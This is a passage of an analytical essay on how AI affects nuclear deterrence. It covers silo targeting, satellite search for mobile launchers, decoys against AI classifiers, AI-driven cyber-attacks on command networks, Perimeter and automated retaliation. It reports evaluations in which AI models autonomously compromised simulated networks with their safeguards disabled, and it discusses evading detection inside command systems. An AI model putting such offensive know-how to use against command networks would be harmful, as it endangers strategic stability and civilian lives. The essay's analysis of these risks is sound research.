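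For decades, two was the practical limit on the number of warheads an attacker could send at each silo. A warhead that exploded nearby without destroying the silo threw up a cloud of dust that could destroy any warhead arriving in the next 20 minutes or so. Accurate warheads seldom miss in this way. When they fail to destroy the silo, it is usually because they malfunctioned before they could explode near it. These failures leave no dust cloud, so a third warhead is worth sending.

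In the model, a 1985 attack with two warheads per silo left 42 of 200 silos intact. Now that each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo, two per silo leave an average of two silos intact, and three leave 0.2. Lieber and Press round 0.2 down to none, although it means there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one silo survives if warheads fail independently. A fault shared by all the missiles could leave many more intact.

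At three warheads per silo, an attack on China's 320 new silos would take 960 warheads, more than half of the 1,770 that the United States has deployed. China had apparently loaded only some of those silos by 2025, but an attacker that doesn't know which ones would have to hit them all, so the empty silos serve as decoys. China could also fire its missiles before the warheads land, which the model leaves out. Lieber and Press say that their numbers are better evidence of a trend than of how vulnerable any particular arsenal is.

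AI has had little to do with making silos vulnerable. Satellites can photograph silos under construction, and missile accuracy came from better gyroscopes, star sightings and fuses. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons* describes the technology as within reach of Russia, China and Pakistan. An AI lead would therefore help less against silos than against forces that hide, though it might make accurate missiles cheaper.

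Accuracy may also weaken a political restraint on attacking, the prospect of killing huge numbers of civilians. Lieber and Press simulated two attacks on five imaginary hardened sites in North Korea. In the first simulation, ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level killed millions of people across the peninsula, mostly through fallout. In the second, twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploding higher up destroyed the same sites with about as many deaths as a conventional campaign, provided the sites were outside cities. But aircraft dropped those smaller bombs, and aircraft would find it much harder to reach hundreds of silos deep inside Russia or China without giving warning.

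### Mobile launchers in and out of garrison

A mobile launcher has much less armour than a silo and relies on movement for protection. In its peacetime garrison it is stationary, and its shelter may withstand about 1,000 psi, a third of the hardness in the silo example. To carry out a surprise attack, the attacker mainly needs to know where the garrisons are.

In a crisis the launchers would drive out to roads, forests and prepared shelters. Dispersed launchers have historically been very hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Belfer Center summary, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles despite its far more advanced forces.

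Radar satellites have improved the odds since then, because newer processing lets them detect moving vehicles as well as parked ones. Lieber and Press report that civilian radar satellites can scan a strip about 150 kilometres wide for moving trucks. A strip centred on a garrison covers every road within two hours' drive.

The weakness of satellite surveillance is the gap between passes, known as the revisit time. A launcher can hide under a roof while a satellite is overhead and drive on once the satellite has passed. In the North Korean case, each satellite makes about 2.5 useful passes a day. Lieber and Press calculated that the United States and its allies could cut the gap to 24 minutes by sharing all their data. The table applies their rate of passes to larger, evenly spaced fleets and assumes a launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour.

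| Gap between passes | Radar satellites needed | Distance a launcher can drive unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 24 | 16 km |
| 5 minutes | 115 | 3.3 km |
| 1 minute | 576 | 0.7 km |

With a gap of 24 minutes, a crew that knows the satellites' orbits can reach any shelter within 16 kilometres. With a gap of one minute, a crew moving at the same speed would always need a shelter within about 700 metres. The satellite counts in the article date from 2017. The United States has since begun launching reconnaissance satellites in much larger numbers, but it doesn't publish how many carry radar. pimpale expects AI to make large constellations far cheaper, which would let a leading state afford the one in the bottom row of the table.

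Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that an attacker who finds a mobile launcher must still keep track of it until a weapon arrives. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of 140 square kilometres. If one warhead could destroy any launcher within 4 kilometres (an invented figure), the attacker would need at least three warheads to cover that area. More satellites would not lower this number unless the warhead could change its aim in flight. According to Press, American nuclear weapons generally accept no outside guidance signals, partly because an enemy might corrupt them.

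Drones can watch an area for longer than satellites can. In the same study of North Korea, four drones circling 80 kilometres outside the country could see 54 per cent of its roads, and mountains or distance hid most of the rest. Four stealthy drones inside the country could inspect suspicious vehicles along 84 per cent of the roads within five minutes. Together the two groups covered 97 per cent of the roads.

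These results for North Korea don't transfer easily to China or Russia. China is about 80 times as large and Russia about 140 times, so drones outside their borders would see only the edges. Both countries also have much stronger air defences and are working on anti-satellite weapons. Lieber and Press answer that a country hiding its launchers must defeat every kind of sensor at once, and that its precautions can create new weaknesses. For example, a launcher that stays off the radio is harder to locate but also harder to send orders to, and one that avoids the coast has fewer roads to use.

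### A hundred launchers and four hundred decoys

Radar satellite images often show only that a moving object is about the size of a truck. With thousands of images an hour, software would have to pick out which trucks are launchers, and decoys are meant to make it pick wrongly.

Suppose a state has 100 launchers on the roads and 400 decoys. An attacker that can't tell them apart has 500 aim points. Now suppose the attacker's AI system identifies 90 per cent of the decoys but also mistakes 2 per cent of the launchers for decoys. That leaves 40 decoys and 98 launchers, or 138 aim points. The attacker has 362 fewer aim points, but it doesn't fire at the two misidentified launchers, which can then retaliate.

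The table shows how the result changes if either side improves.

| Situation | Decoys rejected | Launchers wrongly rejected | Aim points | Launchers spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 0% | 0% | 500 | 0 |
| The example above | 90% | 2% | 138 | 2 |
| More realistic decoys | 50% | 2% | 298 | 2 |
| Launchers disguised as decoys | 90% | 20% | 120 | 20 |
| Much better classifier | 99% | 0.1% | 104 | 0.1 |

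Making decoys more realistic forces the attacker to cover 160 more aim points, but it saves no launchers if the attacker has enough warheads. Making real launchers look like decoys saves 18 more launchers, even though the attack then appears to need fewer aim points. A country hiding its launchers from a rival with plenty of warheads should therefore put at least as much effort into disguising them as into perfecting its decoys.

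Buying more decoys still helps against an attacker with a limited arsenal. If the attacker can recognise 90 per cent of decoys, ten more add one target on average, which uses up two warheads if the attacker sends two to each target. This is worthwhile if ten decoys cost less than two warheads and the missiles that carry them. If the attacker can recognise 99 per cent, the defender needs a hundred more decoys to use up two warheads.

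Chinese companies already sell such decoys, including full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, as well as camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors (Defense One, 2025). *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the Chinese army also trains troops to change how their vehicles look to sensors so that an opponent's AI misidentifies them. These efforts concern warfare in general, and neither source shows that China uses them to protect nuclear launchers.

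Decoys can also endanger the people who live near them. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) raises the question of who is responsible when a deception draws fire onto civilians at a false location. In the example, a nuclear weapon would explode at each of the 138 aim points, including the 40 that have no launcher.

### Whether AI helps hiding more than finding

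Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has argued for years that AI will help deception more than detection. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that the hider can build an accurate model of how its forces look to a sensor, because it knows where they are and can measure them from every angle. The finder has to learn from noisy, incomplete data, some of which the hider may have planted.

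AI makes it possible to use this advantage systematically. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces fakes and another learns to spot them, and each improves through the competition. Engineers have used this method to make photographs of people who don't exist, and Geist and Blumenthal expect it to work for the radar or infrared signature of a missile launcher as well. The hider could also add artificial oddities to its genuine signals, so that the finder never gets a clean example of the real thing. Or it could arrange decoys, radio traffic and real vehicles into a scene that neither people nor software can make sense of.

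They add that any system for combining sensor data depends on assumptions, and that even a superintelligent AI will reach wrong conclusions if those assumptions are wrong.

Press replies that early AI systems were easy to fool, but that machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in noise and he expects it to improve with more data and computing power. A separate RAND study of adversarial attacks, which are patterns designed to make an AI system overlook an object, also found them less dangerous in practice than academic papers imply. The hider needs to know a lot about the finder's system, and the finder can weaken the attack by combining several sensors. The study adds that other ways of hiding things are often cheaper and more effective. It therefore weakens the part of Geist's case that relies on adversarial attacks, but leaves nets, smoke and dummy vehicles as useful as before.

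*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, treats hiding against finding as one of four contests that shape how armed forces fight. The others are numbers against quality, central against local command, and cyber-attack against cyber-defence. The report recommends that the United States use AI for deception, among other things. According to ScienceBlog's article on the report, *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, AI may thicken the fog of war, partly through swarms of autonomous decoys. Geist is one of the report's authors, so the report shouldn't count as independent support for his view. It is also a preliminary assessment of warfare in general, where hiding most of a force is a success. A nuclear attacker has a stricter task, because it must find nearly all of its rival's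 weapons.

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) summarises Geist as arguing that this fog allows nuclear deterrence to hold. That seems right for the attacker, but it is less clear that the defender would feel safe. Geist and Blumenthal predict a "more jittery world", in which neither side can judge the balance between them. A government that can't tell whether its decoys are working may doubt that it could retaliate after an attack, and be tempted to fire early.

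### If the hider's AI is much weaker

Geist's argument is most convincing when both sides have similar AI. A hider can test its decoys only against the best detector it has. If the finder's detector is years ahead, a decoy that passes all the hider's tests may fail immediately against it, and the hider may not learn this until the attack. Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy because forces can go from safe to exposed almost overnight without their owner noticing.

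The finder may be able to work out which launchers are real. If a sensor follows a launcher from the garrison gate, a decoy further down the road is useless however realistic it looks. Press describes how the United States watched Soviet forces in peacetime to learn their routes, timing and radio habits. A state that keeps some launchers out of garrison to protect them from surprise attack therefore also gives its rival training data.

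Even with a large AI lead, an attacker would be unsure how often its classifier misses launchers. In the last row of the table, the classifier misses only one launcher in a thousand, which gives the attacker about a 90 per cent chance of missing none, but the attacker would need to know that the error rate was that low. To be 95 per cent confident that it was even below one in a hundred, the attacker would have to test the classifier on about 300 confirmed launchers without a mistake. A rival with 100 launchers doesn't offer that many independent tests, and it may save its best disguises for a war. Realistic simulations could help, but they would depend on the attacker's assumptions about how the rival hides its launchers.

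The safest methods for a state with weak AI are those that leave no image to analyse. It could move 100 launchers through tunnels or covered roads among 500 identical shelters. However good its image analysis was, the attacker would have to hit all 500 shelters, which would take 1,000 warheads at two per shelter. pimpale accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but expects an attacker with better AI to find countermeasures faster. Sensors on the ground might pick up the sound, vibration or radiation of a loaded launcher, so the state would also have to guard the area around every shelter.

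Russia and China have the land and money for such a system. Pakistan, which has no SSBNs, and North Korea have less of both, and they would suffer more from losing their mobile launchers. Somebody has to know which shelters are full, and even a large shelter system depends on keeping that secret. If the list is on a computer, a rival with much better AI might find it easier to steal the list than to search the shelters.

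## Cyber-attack on nuclear command networks

A rival that stole the list of which shelters hold missiles would know where to aim. If it also got into the network that carries launch orders, it might be able to prevent retaliation by blocking those orders, without hitting the missiles.

AI systems became much better at breaking into computer networks in 2026, and public tests have measured the improvement. But these tests use simulated company networks, and nuclear command networks have protections that few companies would tolerate.

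### What a command network does

A nuclear command network has to warn a government that it is under attack, let its leaders confer and decide, and transmit their order to the crews. Satellites and radars provide the warning. To make the decision, a leader must be alive, able to reach advisers and able to prove their own identity. The order must reach silos, submarines or launchers in a form the crews can check. An attacker could interfere at any of these points, for example by blinding the sensors or making a genuine order look false.

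The network must also prevent unauthorised launches, and this safeguard can help an attacker. If a crew needs a code to fire a weapon, an attacker can disable the weapon by blocking the code. Britain accepts more risk of an unauthorised launch. Each prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and each submarine carries one in a safe. A cyber-attack can't change the letter, but Britain has to trust the crew not to launch without authorisation.

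Redundancy is the main protection. The United States can send orders by cable, satellite and several kinds of radio, and it has aircraft that trail very long antennas to reach submarines. Suppose a state has four links and an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of disabling each one. If the links fail independently, the chance of losing all four is 0.2⁴, or one in 625. Extra links don't protect against a weakness that they all share. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker knows of such a flaw and can use it to disable every link, the chance of losing all four rises to just over 5 per cent.

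In October 2010, launch crews at an American base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force blamed a hardware fault, and officials said an aircraft crew could still have launched the missiles. The incident shows the value of a backup that works differently from the main system.

Command networks also stay off the public internet, so an attacker needs some other way in, which makes an attack much harder but not impossible. Around 2010 a program called Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control computers had no internet connection. Its makers needed long preparation and detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment.

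Old hardware gives some protection too. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that relays nuclear orders. Few hackers know such machines, and an attacker can't easily get one to practise on. But old equipment may be hard to patch or unable to run modern security controls, as a security executive says in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to take such systems offline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Old command computers are already offline, so they are reasonably safe while the isolation holds and probably very exposed if it fails. The United States is modernising its command network, which will add newer security but also much more software.

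### What AI systems achieved in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to complete all 32. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

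A newer version of the same model soon succeeded in six of ten. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial equipment, which the earlier version had not. AISI reported these results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also reported that, in shorter exercises, the length of task the best models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend.

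Both simulated networks were small and undefended, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy. It had stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. In December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
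| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker could afford repeated attempts at these prices.

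A perfect score over twelve runs leaves the true success rate uncertain. A model that succeeds only 78 per cent of the time would still succeed in twelve runs in a row about once in 20 tries. That rate would satisfy a criminal, who can attack another company after a failure. But a state that had to silence four separate command links, with a 78 per cent chance at each, would leave at least one working almost two times in three.

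In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI had already classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting serious flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. According to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, an article on the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, the behaviour that AISI observed supports the same rating for both Astra models.

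Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52 per cent on challenges that involve evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. Evading detection may be the more important skill against a command network, because an intruder might have to stay hidden for months.

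None of these tests measures an attack on an isolated military system. In Zero Energy the models had network access from the start, and a configuration error put them further inside than AISI had intended. No security team was watching, and some of the network's usual protections were off. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The target ran ordinary commercial software, which a model can learn about from public documents, whereas much of a nuclear command network has no public documentation.

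Other features of the tests may make the models look weaker than they are. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI expects that better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. It also concedes that the test network had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. But this makes the tests more comparable to military command networks, which don't depend on commercial cloud services in the way that most companies do.

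### Disabling missiles before they fly

An attacker could also interfere with the missiles themselves before they are launched. American planners call this "left of launch", after its position on a timeline that runs from left to right. The term covers cyber-attacks, electronic interference and sabotaged parts, and some people also use it for ordinary strikes on launchers.

Much of the appeal of cyber-attacks on missile systems is financial. In 2014 the heads of the US Army and Navy warned the defence secretary in a memo that the country's approach to missile defence was unsustainable. They asked for cheaper options, including "left of launch" methods, which stop missiles before they are fired. A hidden fault in a guidance system might stop every missile of that type, which would otherwise take at least one interceptor each.

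The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Several North Korean missiles then failed in tests. But new missiles often fail without sabotage, and outside analysts disagreed about whether the American effort had achieved much. North Korea successfully tested intercontinental missiles later in 2017.

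An attacker planning a first strike would have the same trouble judging whether its sabotage had worked. It can't test the sabotage on the real missiles without risking discovery, and partial success is of little use when a few missiles are enough to retaliate.

Russia and China also have reason to worry about a programme aimed at North Korea. They can't inspect the tools, and they have to consider whether the same tools would work on their own missiles.

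### When a government suspects an intruder

A state can lose confidence in its command network even if the network still works. Suppose a government finds a rival's software in one of its four command links. It believes there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival got into each of the other three as well, and it searches them with a method that detects half of all intrusions. The search finds nothing. The chance that any one of the three has an intruder falls only to 25 per cent:

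(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.25

If each of the three links has a 25 per cent chance of being compromised and the intrusions are independent, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one link is compromised, but less than a 2 per cent chance that all three are. A calm government would conclude that its orders would almost certainly get through. But if the rival used the same route into all three links and hid in the same way each time, the chance that all three are compromised is 25 per cent. The government cannot easily tell which case it is in.

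A state that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network may not know what the intruder wants. Software meant to read messages can look much like software meant to block them. Many command systems also carry orders for conventional forces, so a rival that breaks in to prepare for a conventional war might alarm the people responsible for nuclear weapons. They might respond by putting weapons on alert or by letting lower-ranking officers authorise a launch. Both steps make it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation, but they also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

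A rival with secret access to a nuclear command network can't safely use that access as a threat, because the victim would fix the vulnerability as soon as it learned of it. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay pointed out in 2017 that this need for secrecy makes a crisis more dangerous. The state with access knows that it is stronger and may push harder, while the other state believes that its nuclear force is intact and sees no reason to give way.

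An attacker can also lose secret access over time. Suppose routine maintenance has a 5 per cent chance each month of removing an undetected intruder from a link. After a year, the intruder has a 54 per cent chance (0.95¹²) of still having access to any one link, and about a 9 per cent chance (0.95⁴⁸) of still having access to all four. An attacker would have to keep checking its access, and each check risks detection.

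AI might help attackers regain lost access faster. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that cyber-attacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. One reason is that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which makes them hard to time with a military operation. An AI system that could run a whole attack by itself would remove much of that delay. Withers adds that attacks at machine speed would leave people less able to de-escalate.

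### Whether defence costs too much

In the long run AI may help defenders more than attackers. The owner of a program can read its source code, test it before anyone uses it and repair it, while an attacker can exploit only the flaws that remain. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43, according to Jamf's *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*. In the RAND report on four military competitions, Burdette and colleagues recommend that the United States use AI to make its forces more resilient to cyber-attack.

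Suppose AI eventually cut the number of flaws in a command system from 1,000 to 100. If an attacker has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, its chance of finding at least one falls from 99 per cent to 39 per cent. But if AI also makes the attacker ten times as likely to find each remaining flaw, the chance is back to 99 per cent.

| Flaws in the system | Chance of finding each flaw | Chance of finding at least one |
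|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 5% | 99% |

A defender whose AI is as good as the attacker's can find and fix most of the flaws that the attacker would have found, but a defender with weaker AI fixes the easy ones and leaves those that only the better system can find. The long-run case for defence is therefore much stronger when the two sides have equally good AI than when the defender has fallen behind. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also considers the defenders' advantage conditional, calling it "far from guaranteed".

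Withers is more worried about cost. Older security tools needed little computing power, but the best AI systems are expensive to run. Defenders may be unable to afford to run them on every system they own, while an attacker only has to pay to run them against the few targets it chooses.

The price of the Zero Energy test gives a rough idea of how much this matters for nuclear command networks. If a thorough search cost $168 per system, searching 10,000 systems every week would cost about $87 million a year. Any of the larger nuclear powers could afford that for its command network. Searching 10 million systems across an economy every week would cost about $87 billion a year. Withers's argument is therefore more convincing for a whole country than for its nuclear command network, which is small and extremely valuable.

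Repairing flaws is likely to be a bigger problem than finding them. In the DARPA contest, the AI systems failed to repair 11 of the flaws they had found. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours, but nobody should change nuclear launch software that quickly. A faulty repair could block a genuine order, which is what the attacker wants. As Withers points out, unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers, who can often tolerate a failed attempt or some collateral damage.

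Replacing old equipment takes longer still, and the danger is greatest before that work is finished. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this argument about organisations that are slow to update their defences. A shortage of skilled labour used to limit the number of attacks, and AI could remove that limit before they catch up. The NCSC has recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers used known weaknesses, but worked faster and more cheaply.

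Those attacks hit civilian organisations, but military bases often rely on civilian power and telephone lines. Withers reports that American intelligence agencies judge that Chinese state hackers are positioning themselves in US infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a crisis. Command posts have their own generators and radios, but a government that loses its ordinary communications during a crisis has fewer ways to check whether an alarm is real.

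Access to the best models is also unequal. Models that anyone can download trail the leading ones by about seven months on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. Even a small lead can matter a great deal for tasks at the limit of what models can do. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successor solved it every time. A government that works closely with the leading companies may also get models without the usual safeguards, as AISI did for its tests. Its rivals would have to steal such models or build their own.

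A state with weaker AI can still protect its orders by using couriers, simple radios that share no parts with the main network, and sealed instructions like Britain's letters of last resort. These cost little compared with missiles or submarines, but some are slow. A submarine that can stay hidden for weeks can wait for a late order, but mobile launchers under attack may have only minutes. A state that depends on such launchers therefore has more reason to let local commanders fire on their own authority, or to arrange for retaliation that needs no new order.

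## Perimeter and launch on warning

A state that doubts its missiles or its leaders would survive an attack can plan to fire as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles, a policy strategists call launch on warning. Or it can prepare a way to send the launch order after an attack has killed the people who would normally give it. The Soviet Union did this with a system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand.

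Launch on warning protects missiles in silos, which accurate warheads would otherwise destroy. Perimeter helps a state retaliate if its weapons survive an attack but its government does not. Both raise the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

### How long a government has to decide

A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine about 15, according to Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, a 2019 article by American nuclear deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. Much of that time passes before a leader can decide. Infrared satellites detect a missile's exhaust soon after launch, but radars can confirm the attack only when the missile comes into view. After the decision, crews must receive and check the order, and their missiles must clear the silos.

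In the table, the flight times are Lowther and McGiffin's and the other figures are rough assumptions, all in minutes.

| Stage | Long-range missile | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection by satellite | 2 | 2 |
| Radar confirmation and assessment | 8 | 3 |
| Sending and checking the order | 5 | 5 |
| Launching and getting clear | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the decision | 10 | 0 |

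Published estimates of the time left for an American president are slightly lower. Lowther and McGiffin give "at most, six minutes" in 2019, and their 2024 follow-up in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, gives less than ten. In the submarine case, a leader could gain three minutes by not waiting for the radar, but would then rely on a single type of sensor.

The danger of a short warning also depends on what the missile can destroy. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, was not very worried about a gap in Russia's radar coverage to the north-east, because only older American missiles, carried by submarines in the Pacific, could exploit it, and they could not destroy hardened targets. The US Navy has since replaced them with the Trident II, which is accurate enough to threaten silos.

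Lowther and McGiffin also quote a RAND engineer as saying that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. But a missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers only about 550 kilometres in that time, so the ship or aircraft that fires it must be close to its target.

Podvig writes that, with so little time, the procedures for assessing a warning and deciding on a response have to be "almost automatic". How far a leader should trust a warning also depends on the political situation. Suppose a system never misses a real attack and gives one convincing false alarm every 20 years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 a year, only about 2 per cent of alarms are real. In a crisis, the chance of an attack might be 5 per cent in a single month, and an alarm from the same system would then have a 92 per cent chance of being real. A leader who was right to dismiss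 the alarm in peacetime would therefore have good reason to believe it in a crisis.

In January 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, causing a false alarm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* says the detection set off alerts on the nuclear briefcases of President Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the general staff. They followed the rocket on their terminals, and the crisis ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision.

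### What sets off Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that Perimeter entered service in 1985, based on a *Wired* interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) gives the year as 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry's website.

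Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the system, on how it worked. If the leaders feared an attack, they could give permission in advance. Officers in a deep bunker could then launch command rockets, but only if seismic sensors detected nuclear explosions and the bunker had lost all communications. The rockets would broadcast the order to fire as they flew, so it could reach surviving missiles even if the attack had destroyed the cables and command posts on the ground.

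In Hoffman's account, people make two decisions: leaders decide to switch the system on, and officers decide to launch the rockets. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) also describes a system that transfers launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Other accounts leave the officers out. The Moscow Times (2020) describes a system that would trigger missile launches automatically, and the War on the Rocks article mentions only a loss of contact with the leadership as the trigger. Both are brief summaries, so Hoffman's more detailed account is probably a better guide to the Soviet design.

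Much less is known about the system today. Ryabikhin notes that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* quotes a former commander, Viktor Yesin, as saying in 2018 that it had "even been improved", but Warrior Maven notes that outsiders don't know what he meant. Ryabikhin also mentions an unconfirmed claim that the central component uses AI software. These accounts don't establish whether an officer still has to launch the rockets.

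Perimeter may have made the Soviet Union less likely to fire on a false alarm. A leader who expects an attack to kill him within ten minutes and end his country's ability to retaliate has a strong reason to fire at once. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait to see whether anything exploded. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter top secret, and a system can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. According to Air University, once the United States learned of Perimeter, it signalled through its nuclear doctrine that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly.

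Requiring several conditions at once also reduces the risk of an accident. Suppose that during a crisis the sensors have a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting nuclear explosions, and the bunker has a one in 100 chance of losing all its communications. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is one in 100,000. But if a rival has already cut the communications with a cyber-attack, one condition is met and the risk rises to one in 1,000, with the officers' judgement as the only remaining safeguard against a mistaken launch.

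### The case for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that new Russian and Chinese weapons might leave an American president too little time to respond. They considered three other solutions before turning to automation. The United States could build forces that could survive a surprise attack, for example by putting its land-based missiles on trucks and trains, but this would mean accepting many American deaths before responding. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place its own missiles close to its rivals, so that they had equally little time and more reason to negotiate.

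Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack and choose among responses the president had approved in advance. It would go further than Perimeter, because the software would assess the attack and select the response itself. They don't insist on this option, and they admit that AI has failed in many ways and that nobody can train a system on repeated nuclear wars. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), Lowther acknowledged that the reaction to their article had been "mostly critical" and that its title was meant to provoke.

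Under the plan described in the follow-up article, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only speed up the warning and remind the president of that choice. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, and the system would then carry out the chosen response by itself. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises, so at present they would face the decision for the first time during an attack.

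Planning and practice would be useful even without the automatic mode. The case for that mode is weaker, especially for the United States. Its submarines at sea are very likely to survive a surprise attack, so it could still retaliate hours later if it lost every silo. The president has only two reasons to decide within minutes: the silo missiles could be destroyed, and the president may soon be dead. If the president died, a successor could give the order. North Korea has no comparable submarine force, and its leadership would be easier to wipe out, so it has more reason to want an automatic system.

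To reduce errors, Lowther and McGiffin propose having several differently designed algorithms check each piece of data and call in a person if they disagree. But like spare command links, these algorithms can still share a weakness, because their designers would have to train them on much the same simulated attacks.

### False alarms and false data

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to be much larger. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently caused the false alarm.

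Schwartz and Horowitz say that Soviet leaders could have retaliated immediately if Petrov had reported an attack. That is far from certain, since the leaders could have asked why the ground radars showed nothing. A machine programmed to fire on satellite data alone would have started a nuclear war. Perimeter was not yet in service, but even if it had been switched on, it would not have reacted, because nothing had exploded. The danger of automation therefore depends heavily on the trigger, and launch on warning must be triggered before any explosion.

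Russia's warning system now gives an officer like Petrov less discretion. According to Ryabikhin, its designers first planned a visual channel to let operators judge the situation for themselves, but later removed it. They argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator was less well trained and might be emotional. The system raises the threat level automatically, though an operator can still argue that a warning is wrong.

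AI could make false alarms rarer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that compares a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detects a faulty sensor. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. Agahi warns that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which requires political context the software may lack.

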